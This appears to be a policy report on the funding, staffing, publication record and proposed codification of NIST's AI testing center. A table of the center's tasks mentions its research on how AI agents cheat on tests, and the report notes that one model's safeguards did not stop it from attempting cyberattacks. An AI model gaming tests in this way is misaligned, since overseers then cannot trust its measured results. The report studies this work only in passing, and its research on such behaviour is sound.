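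NIST planned to spend about $11 million of the increase on rapid testing of new American and foreign AI systems. Staff would measure what the systems could do and look for vulnerabilities and national security threats. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of frontier models, with the aim of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

The increase would add 34 positions:

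- 14 AI research scientists, research engineers and evaluation scientists
- 10 computer scientists, IT specialists, data scientists and physical scientists
- two specialists in offensive cybersecurity
- two general technical staff
- one designer of AI standards
- five managers, analysts and support staff

Most of these jobs would pay $143,913 or $169,279 a year. NIST expected to fill the positions gradually, so it budgeted for the equivalent of 25 full-time employees in the first year. Pay and benefits would cost $5.1 million, less than a third of the increase. NIST would spend $3.0 million on research contracts, $2.1 million on other outside services, $1.9 million on communications and utilities, and $1.8 million on equipment. The budget does not list computing separately, and it could fall under several of these categories.

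NIST expected to publish eight reports on rapid tests and evaluations of frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it. By 2029, it expected to publish 12 a year instead of five. Divided evenly, the extra money comes to about $4 million for each additional report in 2027, compared with $2.75 million a report under the existing budget.

The number of reports is a poor measure of the center's work, however. Much of what the center learns from testing unreleased models or working with security agencies may never appear in a public report. The number also doesn't reflect how thorough the tests are, since a brief comparison of two chatbots would count the same as months spent testing a model's ability to attack computer networks.

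### The NIST research the center may need

NIST does not identify which of its other programs the center relies on, but the center's planned work overlaps with several of them, most clearly in biology. The administration wanted the center to test AI systems for chemical and biological threats, yet none of the 34 new job titles is biologist or chemist. The two physical scientists might cover some of this work, and NIST could hire people with a biology background under a more general title.

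The center could also ask NIST's biotechnology program for help. That program studies how to measure biological materials and apply AI to biotechnology. The request would keep all 150 of its positions but cut its funding by a third, so the center might find experts to consult but have trouble getting laboratory work done. The center could instead turn to other agencies on its national security task force, such as the Department of Energy.

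Cybersecurity is less of a concern, because the request would cut NIST's cybersecurity program by only 3 percent. The effect of the large cut to fundamental measurement research is harder to predict. NIST says this research supports its work on newer technologies, but little of it appears directly relevant to testing language models. The cut might affect the center only after several years, if at all.

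The center also shares NIST's aging buildings. The request includes $87.8 million for facilities, of which $53.8 million would cover annual operating costs, leaving $34 million for repairs and improvements.

### The April letter to House appropriators

Twenty-six organizations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee and its CJS subcommittee on 21 April 2026 to ask for more funding for NIST's AI work. ARI (2026) published the letter, titled *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*. No member of Congress signed it, so its figures for NIST's AI funding come from the organizations.

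The signers included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Institute for Progress, Public Knowledge, Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday. They argued that Congress should "not only maintain these funding levels but increase them", because NIST's tests and standards would help American companies compete and help the public trust AI.

Unlike the coalitions of 2024 and 2025, this one did not name a sum. It also did not mention the administration's request for the center or the cuts proposed for NIST's other research. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic had each signed an earlier letter but did not sign this one.

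### The House bill

The House Appropriations Committee reported its bill on 15 May. The bill would give STRS $1.0 billion but reserve $274.6 million of it for earmarks. That would leave $725.4 million for NIST's own research, $3.8 million less than the president requested. The committee's Democrats described this as a cut of $119 million from FY2026.

The table compares the two proposals with the FY2026 act, in millions of dollars.

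| | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | FY2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research (STRS without earmarks) | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Facilities without earmarks | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| Earmarks in research and facilities accounts | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| NIST total | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

The House bill would give NIST $446 million more than the president requested but give its laboratories less. The additional money would go to earmarks and the manufacturing partnership. Less than half of the earmark money would be enough to keep NIST's research funding at its FY2026 level.

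The bill's paragraph on STRS mentions neither AI nor the center, so NIST could lawfully give the center the full increase. If it did, the rest of NIST's research would have about $698 million, $134.5 million less than in FY2026. If the center stayed at $11 million, the rest of the research would lose $118.5 million.

Any instructions on the center would be in the accompanying report, the House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether that report supports the increase.

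The administration's request for the center was about $7 million more than the $20 million a year that H.R. 9363 would authorize.

### The Senate draft

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted its CJS bill on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The text was still labeled a draft for the committee's use before markup, so it carried less weight than the House bill, which a committee had already approved.

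The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary by the Republican majority, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and names AI among the fields the money would support. This figure covers the whole agency. The comparable House figure is $1.30 billion with earmarks or $1.03 billion without them, while the House's $725.4 million is for research alone.

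The summary does not show how much of the $1.1 billion is for research or whether the total includes earmarks. If it includes none, and the Senate kept manufacturing programs at $212 million and facilities at between $88 million and $128 million, research would receive roughly $760 million to $800 million, more than in the House bill but less than in FY2026. Any earmarks would reduce this amount.

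Stand Up for Science Foundation found that the Senate bills kept most civilian research accounts close to their FY2026 levels. NIST seems to have done somewhat worse. Even allowing for rounding, its $1.1 billion is below the $1.1839 billion it had in FY2026, excluding earmarks.

It is also unconfirmed whether the Senate committee's explanatory statement sets a sum for the center. The committee recommended $6 million for the center the year before, so its general support for AI research does not mean it accepted the administration's request for $27 million.

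### What a longer continuing resolution would mean

The continuing resolution was due to expire on 11 December, and in late November negotiators had not yet agreed on funding levels. The center's increase was a tiny part of what they had to settle. On 12 November the administration also asked for $30.1 billion to modernize air traffic control, and within five days raised the request to $50.1 billion.

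At the FY2026 rate, the center would have about $2.2 million for the 72 days to 11 December, compared with $5.3 million at the requested rate. A short extension would delay the increase, but Congress could still provide the full amount in a later act, and STRS money does not expire at the end of the year.

The delay would affect hiring sooner. NIST assumes that the 34 new employees would work three-quarters of the year on average, providing the equivalent of 25 full-time employees. If the money arrived at the beginning of April, halfway through the fiscal year, they could provide the equivalent of only 17, even if all of them started that day.

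NIST committed only $38.2 million of the $51.0 million it assigned to AI in FY2025, so its AI programs began FY2026 with money in reserve. But NIST planned to commit $70.0 million in FY2026, which would use up the reserve before FY2027.

If Congress extended the resolution for the whole year without an exception for the center, the expansion would get no new money. NIST could still shift money to the center from other research, but it would probably have to notify the appropriators first.

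The rest of NIST's laboratories could receive more money under a full-year continuing resolution than under either the request or the House bill. If Congress removed earmarks but kept NIST's research funding level, as it did in FY2025, the laboratories would have $843.9 million. That is $114.7 million more than the president requested and $118.5 million more than the House committee approved.

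## How an appropriation becomes staff, computing and tests

After the president signs an appropriations act, the White House, the Department of Commerce and Congress must review how NIST will use the money. In 2026 that review apparently lasted almost five months. The center then has to compete for specialists with companies that pay far more. Its $10 million a year is enough for perhaps two dozen people, so it relies on AI developers, other agencies and outside researchers for much of what it needs to test models.

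### From signature to spending

OMB first releases the appropriation to the agency in installments, a step called apportionment. The Antideficiency Act normally gives OMB 30 days after enactment to do this and forbids agencies from committing more than OMB has released.

NIST also needs approval for its spend plan, and any of the Department of Commerce, OMB or Congress can delay it. NIST keeps paying its staff while it waits, so it still has some money. It probably continues existing work at about the previous year's rate and postpones new hires and projects.

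On 11 June 2025, Szakal could still give only an estimated date for Congress's approval of the FY2025 plan. Trump had signed the full-year continuing resolution 88 days earlier, and less than four months of the fiscal year remained.

The process was slower the next year. Trump signed the FY2026 act on 23 January 2026, and NIST's plan was due 45 days later, on 9 March. In a presentation on 27 March, Szakal listed the plan as under review in the executive branch, and did so again on 16 June, 144 days after enactment and with 106 days left in the fiscal year. If the June listing was accurate, the plan had not yet reached Congress for approval.

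The June entry was probably current, although the calendar was reused from March. Szakal had updated other entries, including the president's request and the House markup, and would probably have changed this one too if the review had ended.

The delay may have had little effect on the center in FY2026, since its budget had barely changed. It would matter more in a year when Congress approved a large increase, because NIST might not be able to start spending the new money until summer.

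NIST's AI programs were already slow to use their money. In FY2025 they committed 75 percent of the funds NIST assigned them, compared with 97 percent in quantum science and 98 percent in biotechnology, according to NIST. All three programs depended on the same spend plan, so waiting for it does not explain the difference. The loss of AI staff that spring and the difficulty of replacing them are more likely causes. The AI figure covers all of NIST's AI work, so the center's rate could have been higher or lower.

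### Why late money is hard to spend on staff

Applicants for the center's federal jobs must be U.S. citizens and apply through USAJOBS, the government's hiring site. In the winter of 2025–26, NIST warned candidates for an AI research scientist post that reviewers would read only the first two pages of a résumé.

Federal agencies have recently taken about 100 days, on average, from advertising a job to the new employee's first day. At that pace, if NIST had received its FY2026 money on 17 June and advertised a job that day, the employee would have started on 25 September, five days before the fiscal year ended.

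NIST could have kept the unspent salary, because STRS money does not expire. But the employee would have needed a full year's pay from the FY2027 budget, and in September nobody knew what that budget would be. A manager in that position has good reason to buy equipment or sign a one-time contract instead of hiring.

NIST's plans for FY2026 fit this pattern. The agency expected its spending on one category of outside services across AI, quantum science and biotechnology to rise from $8.6 million to $62.7 million. Pay and benefits would rise by only $5.7 million, to $81.5 million. NIST expected spending on the outside services to fall to about $11 million the following year, so it was probably paying for the increase with leftover money that would not recur.

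By the last day of FY2026, none of the center's six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. The teams cover agent security, cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, frontier models, AI use in real workplaces, and partnerships. NIST gave no reason, but the center had an uncertain budget for the coming year and no permanent director. A new director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months, ABC News reported.

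### Kratsios on pay and recruitment

In March 2026, NIST asked its outside advisory committee how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster. Kratsios discussed the same problem before the House Science Committee on 22 July. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that he expected federal research funding as a whole to decline in 2027. But according to FedScoop, he argued that the center needed more money to recruit specialists for tours of duty, though he did not say how much of it should go to higher salaries.

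The highest salary among the 34 new positions in the administration's FY2027 budget request is $169,279 a year, which would make it difficult for NIST to compete with private employers. Someone who planned to return to industry after a year or two might accept that salary for a tour of duty.

Short tours would also create more vacancies. If each person stayed for two years and NIST needed 100 days to find a replacement, every post would be empty about 12 percent of the time. Some staff might also test products from a company they hoped to work for next. Pending bills would let the center pay some specialists more, but it would still need the money for their salaries.

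### The 2025 shutdown

The government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 interrupted NIST's work for 43 days. *Shutdown plans* (Friedman, 2025) reported that the Department of Commerce planned to keep only 1,183 of NIST's 3,426 employees at work and that most research would stop.

The plan made a partial exception for the center, allowing activities "funded through means other than annual appropriations" to continue, according to Axios' *What the government shutdown means for tech* (2025). The center's main funding comes from an annual appropriation, so most of its work probably stopped. The exception might have covered work that other agencies had paid for. It might also have covered work NIST could fund with STRS money left from earlier years, but the wording is unclear on this.

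During a shutdown, NIST took its biometric evaluations offline, including its face recognition program, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate*. If the center had to pause in the same way, it could miss the short period for testing a model before a company releases it.

The administration also began layoffs during the shutdown. Axios (2025) reported fewer than 40 layoffs at NIST, all in the manufacturing partnership and the Baldrige award program, before a judge temporarily blocked the dismissals. The center therefore seems to have lost no staff in these layoffs.

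NIST still lost working time. Furloughed federal employees receive back pay, so NIST had to pay people for weeks when they were not allowed to work. For a staff of 20, each costing $200,000 a year in pay and benefits, 43 days of furlough would cost about $470,000, or nearly 5 percent of a $10 million budget.

### How many people work at the center

NIST's budget documents do not give the center's headcount. The center does not appear on the organization charts in the FY2027 submission, although it reports directly to NIST's director.

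Press reports describe staff losses at the center without giving numbers. In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently and that the cuts would leave the AI Safety Institute "gutted". By October, Axios was reporting that many of the center's employees had been let go that year. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reported that NIST as a whole had lost more than 700 jobs since the start of 2025.

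NIST had the equivalent of 67 full-time staff across all its AI work in FY2025. It planned for 82 in FY2026 and requested money for 111 in FY2027. These figures give a rough upper limit on the number working on AI safety and evaluation. They are statistical estimates, because many NIST scientists divide their time between projects.

Staff growth since the center's founding is hard to measure. NIST counted 28 AI positions in early 2024 and 81 by FY2025, though its research budget had not grown. NIST reorganized its budget categories in between, so much of the increase probably came from counting existing employees as AI staff.

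In FY2026 the center had $11 million of NIST's $56 million for AI. If its share of the staff was the same as its share of the money, it had about 16 people.

### What $10 million, $28 million and $100 million could buy

A simple model shows how many people the center could employ at different budgets. It rests on three assumptions:

- **Pay and benefits:** $200,000 per person each year. This is close to NIST's own estimate of $5.1 million for the equivalent of 25 new employees.
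- **Overhead:** $100,000 per person for offices, equipment, travel and administration. This is a guess, since NIST does not publish a separate overhead rate for the center.
- **Computing and outside testing:** 30 percent of the budget. This is also a guess, and the right share would depend on which models the center tested and who paid to run them.

| | $10 million | $28 million | $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
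| Computing and outside testing | $3.0 million | $8.4 million | $30.0 million |
| Staff and overhead | $7.0 million | $19.6 million | $70.0 million |
| Number of staff | 23 | 65 | 233 |
| Staff if pay and benefits cost twice as much | 14 | 39 | 140 |
| Staff if computing and outside testing took 60 percent | 13 | 37 | 133 |

The three budgets are the center's recent annual allowance, the larger of NIST's two figures for the FY2027 request, and Obernolte's estimate of what the center needs.

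NIST's request gives similar results. Dividing the $16.1 million for expansion by the 34 new positions gives about $472,000 per position, including contracts and equipment. At that rate, the three budgets would support 21, 59 and 212 people.

For the center's actual FY2026 budget of $11 million, the model gives 26 people, compared with 16 based on the center's share of NIST's AI money. The real number is probably in or near that range.

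The computing budget would also limit what the center could do. If renting an advanced AI chip cost $3 an hour, $3 million would keep about 114 chips running all year, and $30 million would pay for about 1,140. Having 114 chips may be enough for many tests of finished models, but it would leave little capacity for running thousands of long trials with AI agents, or for retraining models to see whether their safeguards can be removed.

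Doubling pay would cut staff by about 40 percent at every budget. That could still be worthwhile if the center needs a few people with rare skills, such as finding new software vulnerabilities, more than a large staff.

A sudden increase to $100 million would be hard to spend on staff. The administration planned to add 34 positions in one year. At that pace, the center would need about six years to grow from 23 people to 233. In the meantime, most of the money would have to go to computing, contracts and outside research, or remain unspent.

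### Money and people from elsewhere in government

The center's nearest source of extra help is the rest of NIST's AI budget, about $45 million in FY2026, which pays for test methods and data that the center can use without developing its own. In July 2026, for example, NIST launched a platform that uses exclusive data to grade AI models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). When the center uses such resources, it depends on NIST's leaders and on laboratories with their own priorities.

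Other agencies also pay NIST to do research for them. They provided $113.0 million in FY2025, including $40.3 million from the Department of Defense and $15.5 million from Homeland Security. NIST does not report how much of this went to the center. Such payments could fund tests that the center's own budget would not cover, but the paying agency would choose the subject and could end the work when its needs changed.

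The center can also bring in guest researchers. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offered these positions as well as federal jobs. A guest researcher can stay on the payroll of a university or another employer, which lets the center work with people it could not afford to hire. However, the employer can recall the researcher. If the employer sells AI systems or invests in companies that do, NIST has to manage the conflict of interest.

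The center's Applied Systems team takes on researchers through a National Academies fellowship program with two application rounds a year. This regularly brings in scientists, though they may not have worked at a leading AI company.

The center may also lose staff to other offices. Reuters reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, and that an official there blamed coordination problems with the Department of Commerce. Three people would be more than a tenth of a staff of 16 to 26, and because they are senior, the center would lose an even larger share of its experience.

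The national security task force that the center leads gives it access to expertise that NIST lacks. The task force includes the National Institutes of Health as well as the agencies already mentioned. Specialists at the member agencies can judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen or a nuclear material is dangerous, and some have access to classified information. The center therefore depends on agencies that can limit what it sees and publishes.

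That dependence probably grew on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an order on AI security. The order told the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyberattack abilities. The head of the NSA would decide when to share results with developers and researchers, according to a letter from Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican. Budd wanted the center and the NSA to work together.

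### Help from companies and nonprofits

AI developers give the center access to models they have not released, which it could not buy with a larger appropriation. NIST's agreements with leading developers let the center share its results confidentially, so that a company can fix problems before release. The agreements also waive the usual terms of service, which often forbid users to try to break a model's safeguards. The center signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

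Developers usually run such models on their own computers. If they do not charge the center, they are providing free computing as well as access. That computing could be worth a great deal, since testing an AI agent may require many long attempts at the same task. Hosting the model also lets the developer influence how many attempts the center can make and how early it can begin. A company could withdraw from a voluntary agreement.

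The center can test models with downloadable weights without the developer's help, which is one reason it can publish evaluations of Chinese models more easily. When it tests without that help, it has to pay for the computing itself or find another sponsor.

Nonprofits, universities and specialist companies contribute private benchmarks, which are sets of test problems that model developers have not seen. NIST's partners include RAND, Carnegie Mellon University, SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and METR, which measures how well AI agents complete long tasks. More than 290 organizations belong to NIST's AI consortium. Some partners also supply private data on how people and companies use AI.

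These arrangements save the center from writing every test from scratch, but it may have to keep questions secret to protect a partner's benchmark, which makes its results harder for others to check.

### Assigned tasks and published work

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center 17 tasks. The plan named NIST in more than 25 actions, and other parts of the agency lead some of them. The table compares several of the center's tasks with its main work in 2025 and 2026.

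| Task | Known output |
|---|---|
| Evaluate advanced Chinese models | Reports on DeepSeek models in September 2025 and May 2026, then on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 |
| Test models for national security risks | Interagency task force and agreements with developers; few public results |
| Improve the science of AI measurement | Work on statistics, monitoring of deployed systems, and how AI agents cheat on tests; draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do a task |
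| Help agencies evaluate AI systems | Draft guidelines on automated tests; agreement to support the government's purchasing agency |
| Help set security standards for AI data centers | Workshop and draft standard still planned in March 2026 |
| Measure productivity gains in particular industries | Roundtables on healthcare, finance and education; pilot projects still in design in March 2026 |

The center has also worked on the security of AI agents. It received about 400 responses to a request for information on the subject and built an automated system for finding attacks that work against different models. In the fall of 2026 it published practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation.

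The center has published most on tasks that a small technical team can do alone, such as testing a downloadable model or writing about statistical methods. By March, it had made less visible progress on data centers and productivity, which require cooperation from whole industries. Those projects also began later and may take longer, so a lack of money may not explain the difference.

NIST lists about 18 news items for the center for 2025 and 2026. Four report evaluations of Chinese models, and another describes joint work with the UK institute. The rest include draft guidance, technical articles and announcements of agreements.

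The three evaluations of Chinese models in 2026 and the joint work with the UK add up to four publications. NIST expected the center to publish four rapid tests and evaluations in 2027 if its budget did not grow. The current budget thus seems enough for about one public evaluation every three months, in addition to unpublished work.

In June 2026, press reports suggested that the center had received orders to stop publishing its findings. On 26 June, Budd wrote to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, asking them to let the center publish where possible. He argued that its public research helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Members of Congress were asking about the missing reports in August, and on 8 November ABC News still described publication as stopped.

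By early December, however, NIST's list included evaluations of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which came out on 16 June and 14 August, so publication must have continued in some form or resumed. For this period, the list does not appear to include any evaluation of an unreleased American model by the center alone.

A drop in publications can therefore reflect an order from higher officials rather than a loss of capacity. The center could also publish more without gaining staff of its own if partners supply the test questions and computing.

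Published work can still show that the center can run a particular kind of test. The center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May, so it could assess a major model and release its findings within about a month. It is harder to tell how many models it could test at once or how deeply it could examine them. To judge this, Congress would need to know how many tests the center completed, how much staff time and computing each one took, and which requests it had to turn down.

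### Comparison with the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which does similar work, reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. At $1.30 to the pound, that funding is about $86 million, more than eight times the center's $10 million. Its technical staff alone is roughly four to six times the center's estimated total staff.

The $27 million in the FY2027 request would give the center a little under a third of the UK institute's budget. Obernolte's $100 million would give it slightly more than the institute has.

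The UK institute also has priority access to more than £1 billion worth of computing. That access would not appear in a simple comparison of annual budgets, and the center would have to pay for anything similar or negotiate for it. The institute has long-term funding commitments, which make it easier to offer people jobs and start projects that last several years.

The UK institute's budget works out at up to $860,000 per technical employee, about twice the cost per person in the model above. This is partly because the institute also has policy and operations staff. It also supports outside research through its Alignment Project, which studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend.

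Companies help pay for that project. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, and total funding came to more than £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK institute still has financial ties to the companies whose models it tests, despite its larger public budget.

The UK institute is also close to its country's political leaders. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI and previously led a team at OpenAI. Kratsios hopes the center will attract people with similar experience.

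Counting published evaluations is a less reliable way to compare the two. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together results from many models, while the center often publishes a separate report on one model. The two have also tested models together, including before release in 2024, so a count would include that work once for each.

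## What codification changes when no money comes with it

If Congress wrote the center into law but added nothing to NIST's appropriation, the center could run about as many tests as it does now. The law would make the center harder to close, give companies stronger protection for the information they share, and require NIST to do work it now does by choice. But H.R. 9363, the House bill to codify the center, would not have kept the center's leaders in their jobs in 2026.

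### The case that a statute adds little

The center has tested models since 2024 without a statute, and it has remained in place through a change of party in the White House. In July 2026, the center and the UK institute assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. The center's director resigned the same month.

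Shortages of staff, computing and access to unreleased models limit the center more than any lack of legal authority. H.R. 9363 would not by itself fund staff or computing, and because it keeps testing agreements voluntary, a developer could still refuse to sign one. An appropriation could pay for more staff and computing without any new statute.

The history of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) supports this argument. Congress created OTA through the Technology Assessment Act of 1972 to give its members expert advice on science and technology. The office produced about 750 reports over two decades, and by the mid-1990s it cost about $22 million a year, twice the center's FY2026 budget.

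OTA's founding law protected it better than H.R. 9363 would protect the center. The law had no expiration date. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the office and appointed its director for a six-year term. These protections did not keep OTA open after Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and looked for savings in Congress's own budget. Appropriators gave OTA only enough money to shut down, and it closed in September 1995.

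Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen OTA with an appropriation alone. In 2018 the House rejected an amendment to provide $2.5 million. A year later the House Appropriations Committee included $6 million in its bill for FY2020, but the final act left it out. Meanwhile GAO, which already had money and staff, set up a larger team for technology assessment. Much of the kind of work OTA had done therefore resumed at GAO, while OTA stayed closed even though its statute was still in force.

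The Regional Technology and Innovation Hubs program received some money, but far less than its statute authorized. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress authorized $10 billion over five years for the Department of Commerce to help regions build industries such as quantum computing and biotechnology. It appropriated $541 million for the first two years, about 5 percent of the authorized total. The department named 31 hubs in October 2023, and the following July it chose 12 of them to share about $504 million. The statute let the department designate as many hubs as it liked, but the other 19 received little or no money.

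OTA had its own appropriation, so Congress could close it by removing one item, but NIST pays for the center from STRS, its lump-sum research account. If a statute required NIST to run the center and Congress provided no money specifically for it, NIST's director would still have more than $800 million in research money and a legal duty to spend some of it on the center. Codification without dedicated funding would therefore do more for the center than it did for OTA, unless Congress also barred NIST from spending on the center.

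### The case that a statute matters

The Minority Business Development Agency, also part of the Department of Commerce, shows what a statute can add. President Richard Nixon created its predecessor by executive order in 1969, and the agency had no founding statute until Congress codified it in November 2021.

In March 2025 Trump ordered this agency and several others to eliminate all work not required by statute and reduce the rest to "the minimum presence and function required by law". That minimum could be nothing for an office with no statute. The Department of Commerce removed almost all of the agency's staff. A group of states sued, and in May a federal judge in Rhode Island ordered the administration to reverse the cuts while the case continued. He ruled for the states again in November.

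The statute did not prevent the cuts, but it gave the states a legal basis for challenging them. There is no such basis now for challenging a closure of the center. If the Secretary of Commerce closed it, a court would probably decline to review the decision, as the Supreme Court did in *Lincoln v. Vigil*. If H.R. 9363 were law, closing the center would violate the bill's instruction to establish it at NIST.

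Even then, enforcing the instruction could be difficult. To have standing to sue, a plaintiff would need to show a concrete injury. The states had lost services and grants from the agencies they sued over, but the center mainly tests models and gives few outsiders anything they could claim to have lost. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court also limited suits over agency inaction to specific steps that the law requires. A court could order the Secretary to establish the center or appoint its first director, but it could hardly order the center to test models well.

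Obernolte argues that codification would provide continuity. MeriTalk reported that his proposal built on recommendations from a bipartisan House task force on AI that he co-led in the previous Congress. The center's survival in 2025 does not refute his argument, because it depended on one Secretary's decision to keep the office, which a later Secretary could quickly reverse.

### Powers that need no new appropriation

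A statute can give an office useful powers even when its budget stays flat. The table lists the main ones and shows whether the committee's version of H.R. 9363 includes them.

| Power | In H.R. 9363? | Does using it cost money? |
|---|---|---|
| Special hiring and pay | Yes, for up to 15 people | Yes, more for each person than ordinary hiring |
| Borrowing staff | Only exchanges with similar institutes abroad | Some, for equipment, travel and security checks |
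| Accepting gifts | No | Little, apart from managing conflicts of interest |
| Protecting company information | Yes | Little |
| Fixed duties | Yes | Yes |
| Protection from closure or renaming | Partly, for five years | Yes, because an open center needs staff |

H.R. 9363 would help the center hire by giving it its own special hiring authority for five years. The center now shares NIST's authority, which ends in 2027, with the rest of the agency.

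It is also the power a flat budget would restrict most. The bill would allow salaries up to the vice president's official rate, about $290,000. Fifteen people at that rate would cost $4.4 million a year before benefits, or 40 percent of the center's $11 million budget. Raising 15 existing employees to that rate from $169,279, the top salary in the administration's latest request, would add $1.8 million. The center could use the authority for two or three people with rare skills, but hiring 15 at the top rate would leave little money for anyone else.

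Federal agencies can already borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The act does not cover staff from for-profit companies, where many of the specialists the center wants now work.

H.R. 9363 would not fill that gap. It would let the director exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in countries such as China and Russia that U.S. law treats as adversaries. The Secretary would also have to report each year on staff shortages and could recommend fellowships or temporary assignments from outside government. Congress would decide whether to act on those recommendations.

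The 2024 Senate bill would have let NIST's director accept gifts for its AI work. H.R. 9363 has no such clause, but the omission is less important because the Secretary of Commerce already has a general power to accept gifts that help the department's work. The harder problem is conflict of interest, since AI developers have the most money and computing to offer and also the most to gain from a favorable test.

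Federal law already gives companies' information considerable protection. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information from public requests, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose company secrets without authority. NIST can also sign cooperative research agreements that keep some results private for up to five years.

H.R. 9363 would go further by no longer requiring NIST to show that each item was confidential. That change and the bill's ban on using the information for regulation could persuade a cautious developer to share more, at almost no cost to the center.

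This clause protects only a "covered entity", meaning one that has shown it can develop or evaluate a "covered" AI system, and the center would have up to 180 days to define such systems. Until then, a company could not be sure it was protected. The clause is also in tension with Obernolte's statement in January, reported by MeriTalk, that the center's evaluations were essential to "creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators". Under the clause, a regulator could use the center's testing methods, but not what a developer had told the center about its own model.

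Codification would bring fixed duties and a place in meetings. NIST could no longer drop the duties in the bill just because a Secretary had new priorities. The wording still leaves the director a good deal of choice. For example, the director would have to evaluate American and foreign models, but the bill does not say how many, how often or how thoroughly.

Guaranteeing the director a place in White House discussions of AI policy would take only staff time. It might have helped in June 2026, when Trump's order on AI security gave classified cyber testing to other agencies. But the White House could still ignore the director's advice.

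### What a statute would have changed in 2025 and 2026

When Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he also changed its priorities. Carvao (2025) saw a shift "from safety to secure innovation" and found Lutnick's statement somewhat contradictory. By contrast, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* includes a statement that describes the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. Both readings have some support, because the staff kept testing models but had new instructions about what to prioritize.

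If Congress had passed the Senate's bill in 2024, the law would have required an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute", and Lutnick could not have changed its legal name on his own. He might still have changed its public name. Similarly, Trump authorized the Department of Defense to call itself the Department of War in September 2025, although its legal name stayed the same.

A law would have done more to protect the institute's duties than to protect its name. The 2024 bill included research on the safety of AI models in those duties, so Lutnick could have given that research less attention but could not lawfully have dropped it. The duties in the House Science Committee's version of H.R. 9363 concern security, reliability and competition with foreign adversaries, and none of them uses the word "safety". The bill would therefore make it harder for a later administration to reverse the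 2025 emphasis on those priorities.

The departures of the center's leaders are a clearer test of the bill because it does little to address them. Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, lost the post of director in April 2026 after four days. Representative Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick on 13 August that many people blamed his departure on the administration's hostility toward Anthropic (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

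The next director, Chris Fall, left after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Nobody had given a reason, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026). In his letter, Khanna first writes that Fall resigned, then cites reports that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men. The evidence that the administration forced out Burns is therefore stronger than the evidence that it forced out Fall. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

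H.R. 9363 would not have prevented either departure. It requires the Secretary to appoint a director with suitable experience, but it sets no term and does not limit the reasons for dismissal. It also would not have required a quick replacement, because its three-month deadline for appointing a director runs from enactment and covers only the first appointment. After a later vacancy, the head of NIST could fill in indefinitely.

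Congress could give the director a fixed term, as it did for OTA's director. It could also require the Secretary to give Congress notice and reasons before dismissing the director, as the law already requires for inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct in federal agencies. That requirement did not stop Trump from dismissing about 17 inspectors general without notice in January 2025. A federal judge later found that the dismissals broke the law but did not order the government to reinstate the officials.

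The bill would also do little to keep the center independent of the White House. According to Reuters, the three senior officials the administration planned to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Around April, the month Burns lost his job, Lutnick had invited those two to help run the center. H.R. 9363 places the center at NIST and gives its duties to the director, so the White House could not formally take it over. But the bill does not prohibit NIST from lending staff to the White House, and the center can lose much of its expertise that way even if it stays at NIST.

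The committee's changes gave the White House a larger role. Under the version drafted for introduction in the U.S. House, NIST and the center alone would have decided which AI systems the law covered. The committee's version requires them to coordinate that decision with Kratsios's office, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the government's cybersecurity agency. Those offices have relevant expertise, but disagreements among them could delay a definition that much of the center's work would depend on.

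Publication raises a similar problem. Khanna asked Lutnick why the center had been blocked from publishing its assessments and why it had removed documents about its testing agreements. He was also concerned that its recent reports on Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship, although under Trump's AI Action Plan the center was supposed to study both and publish its findings "as appropriate".

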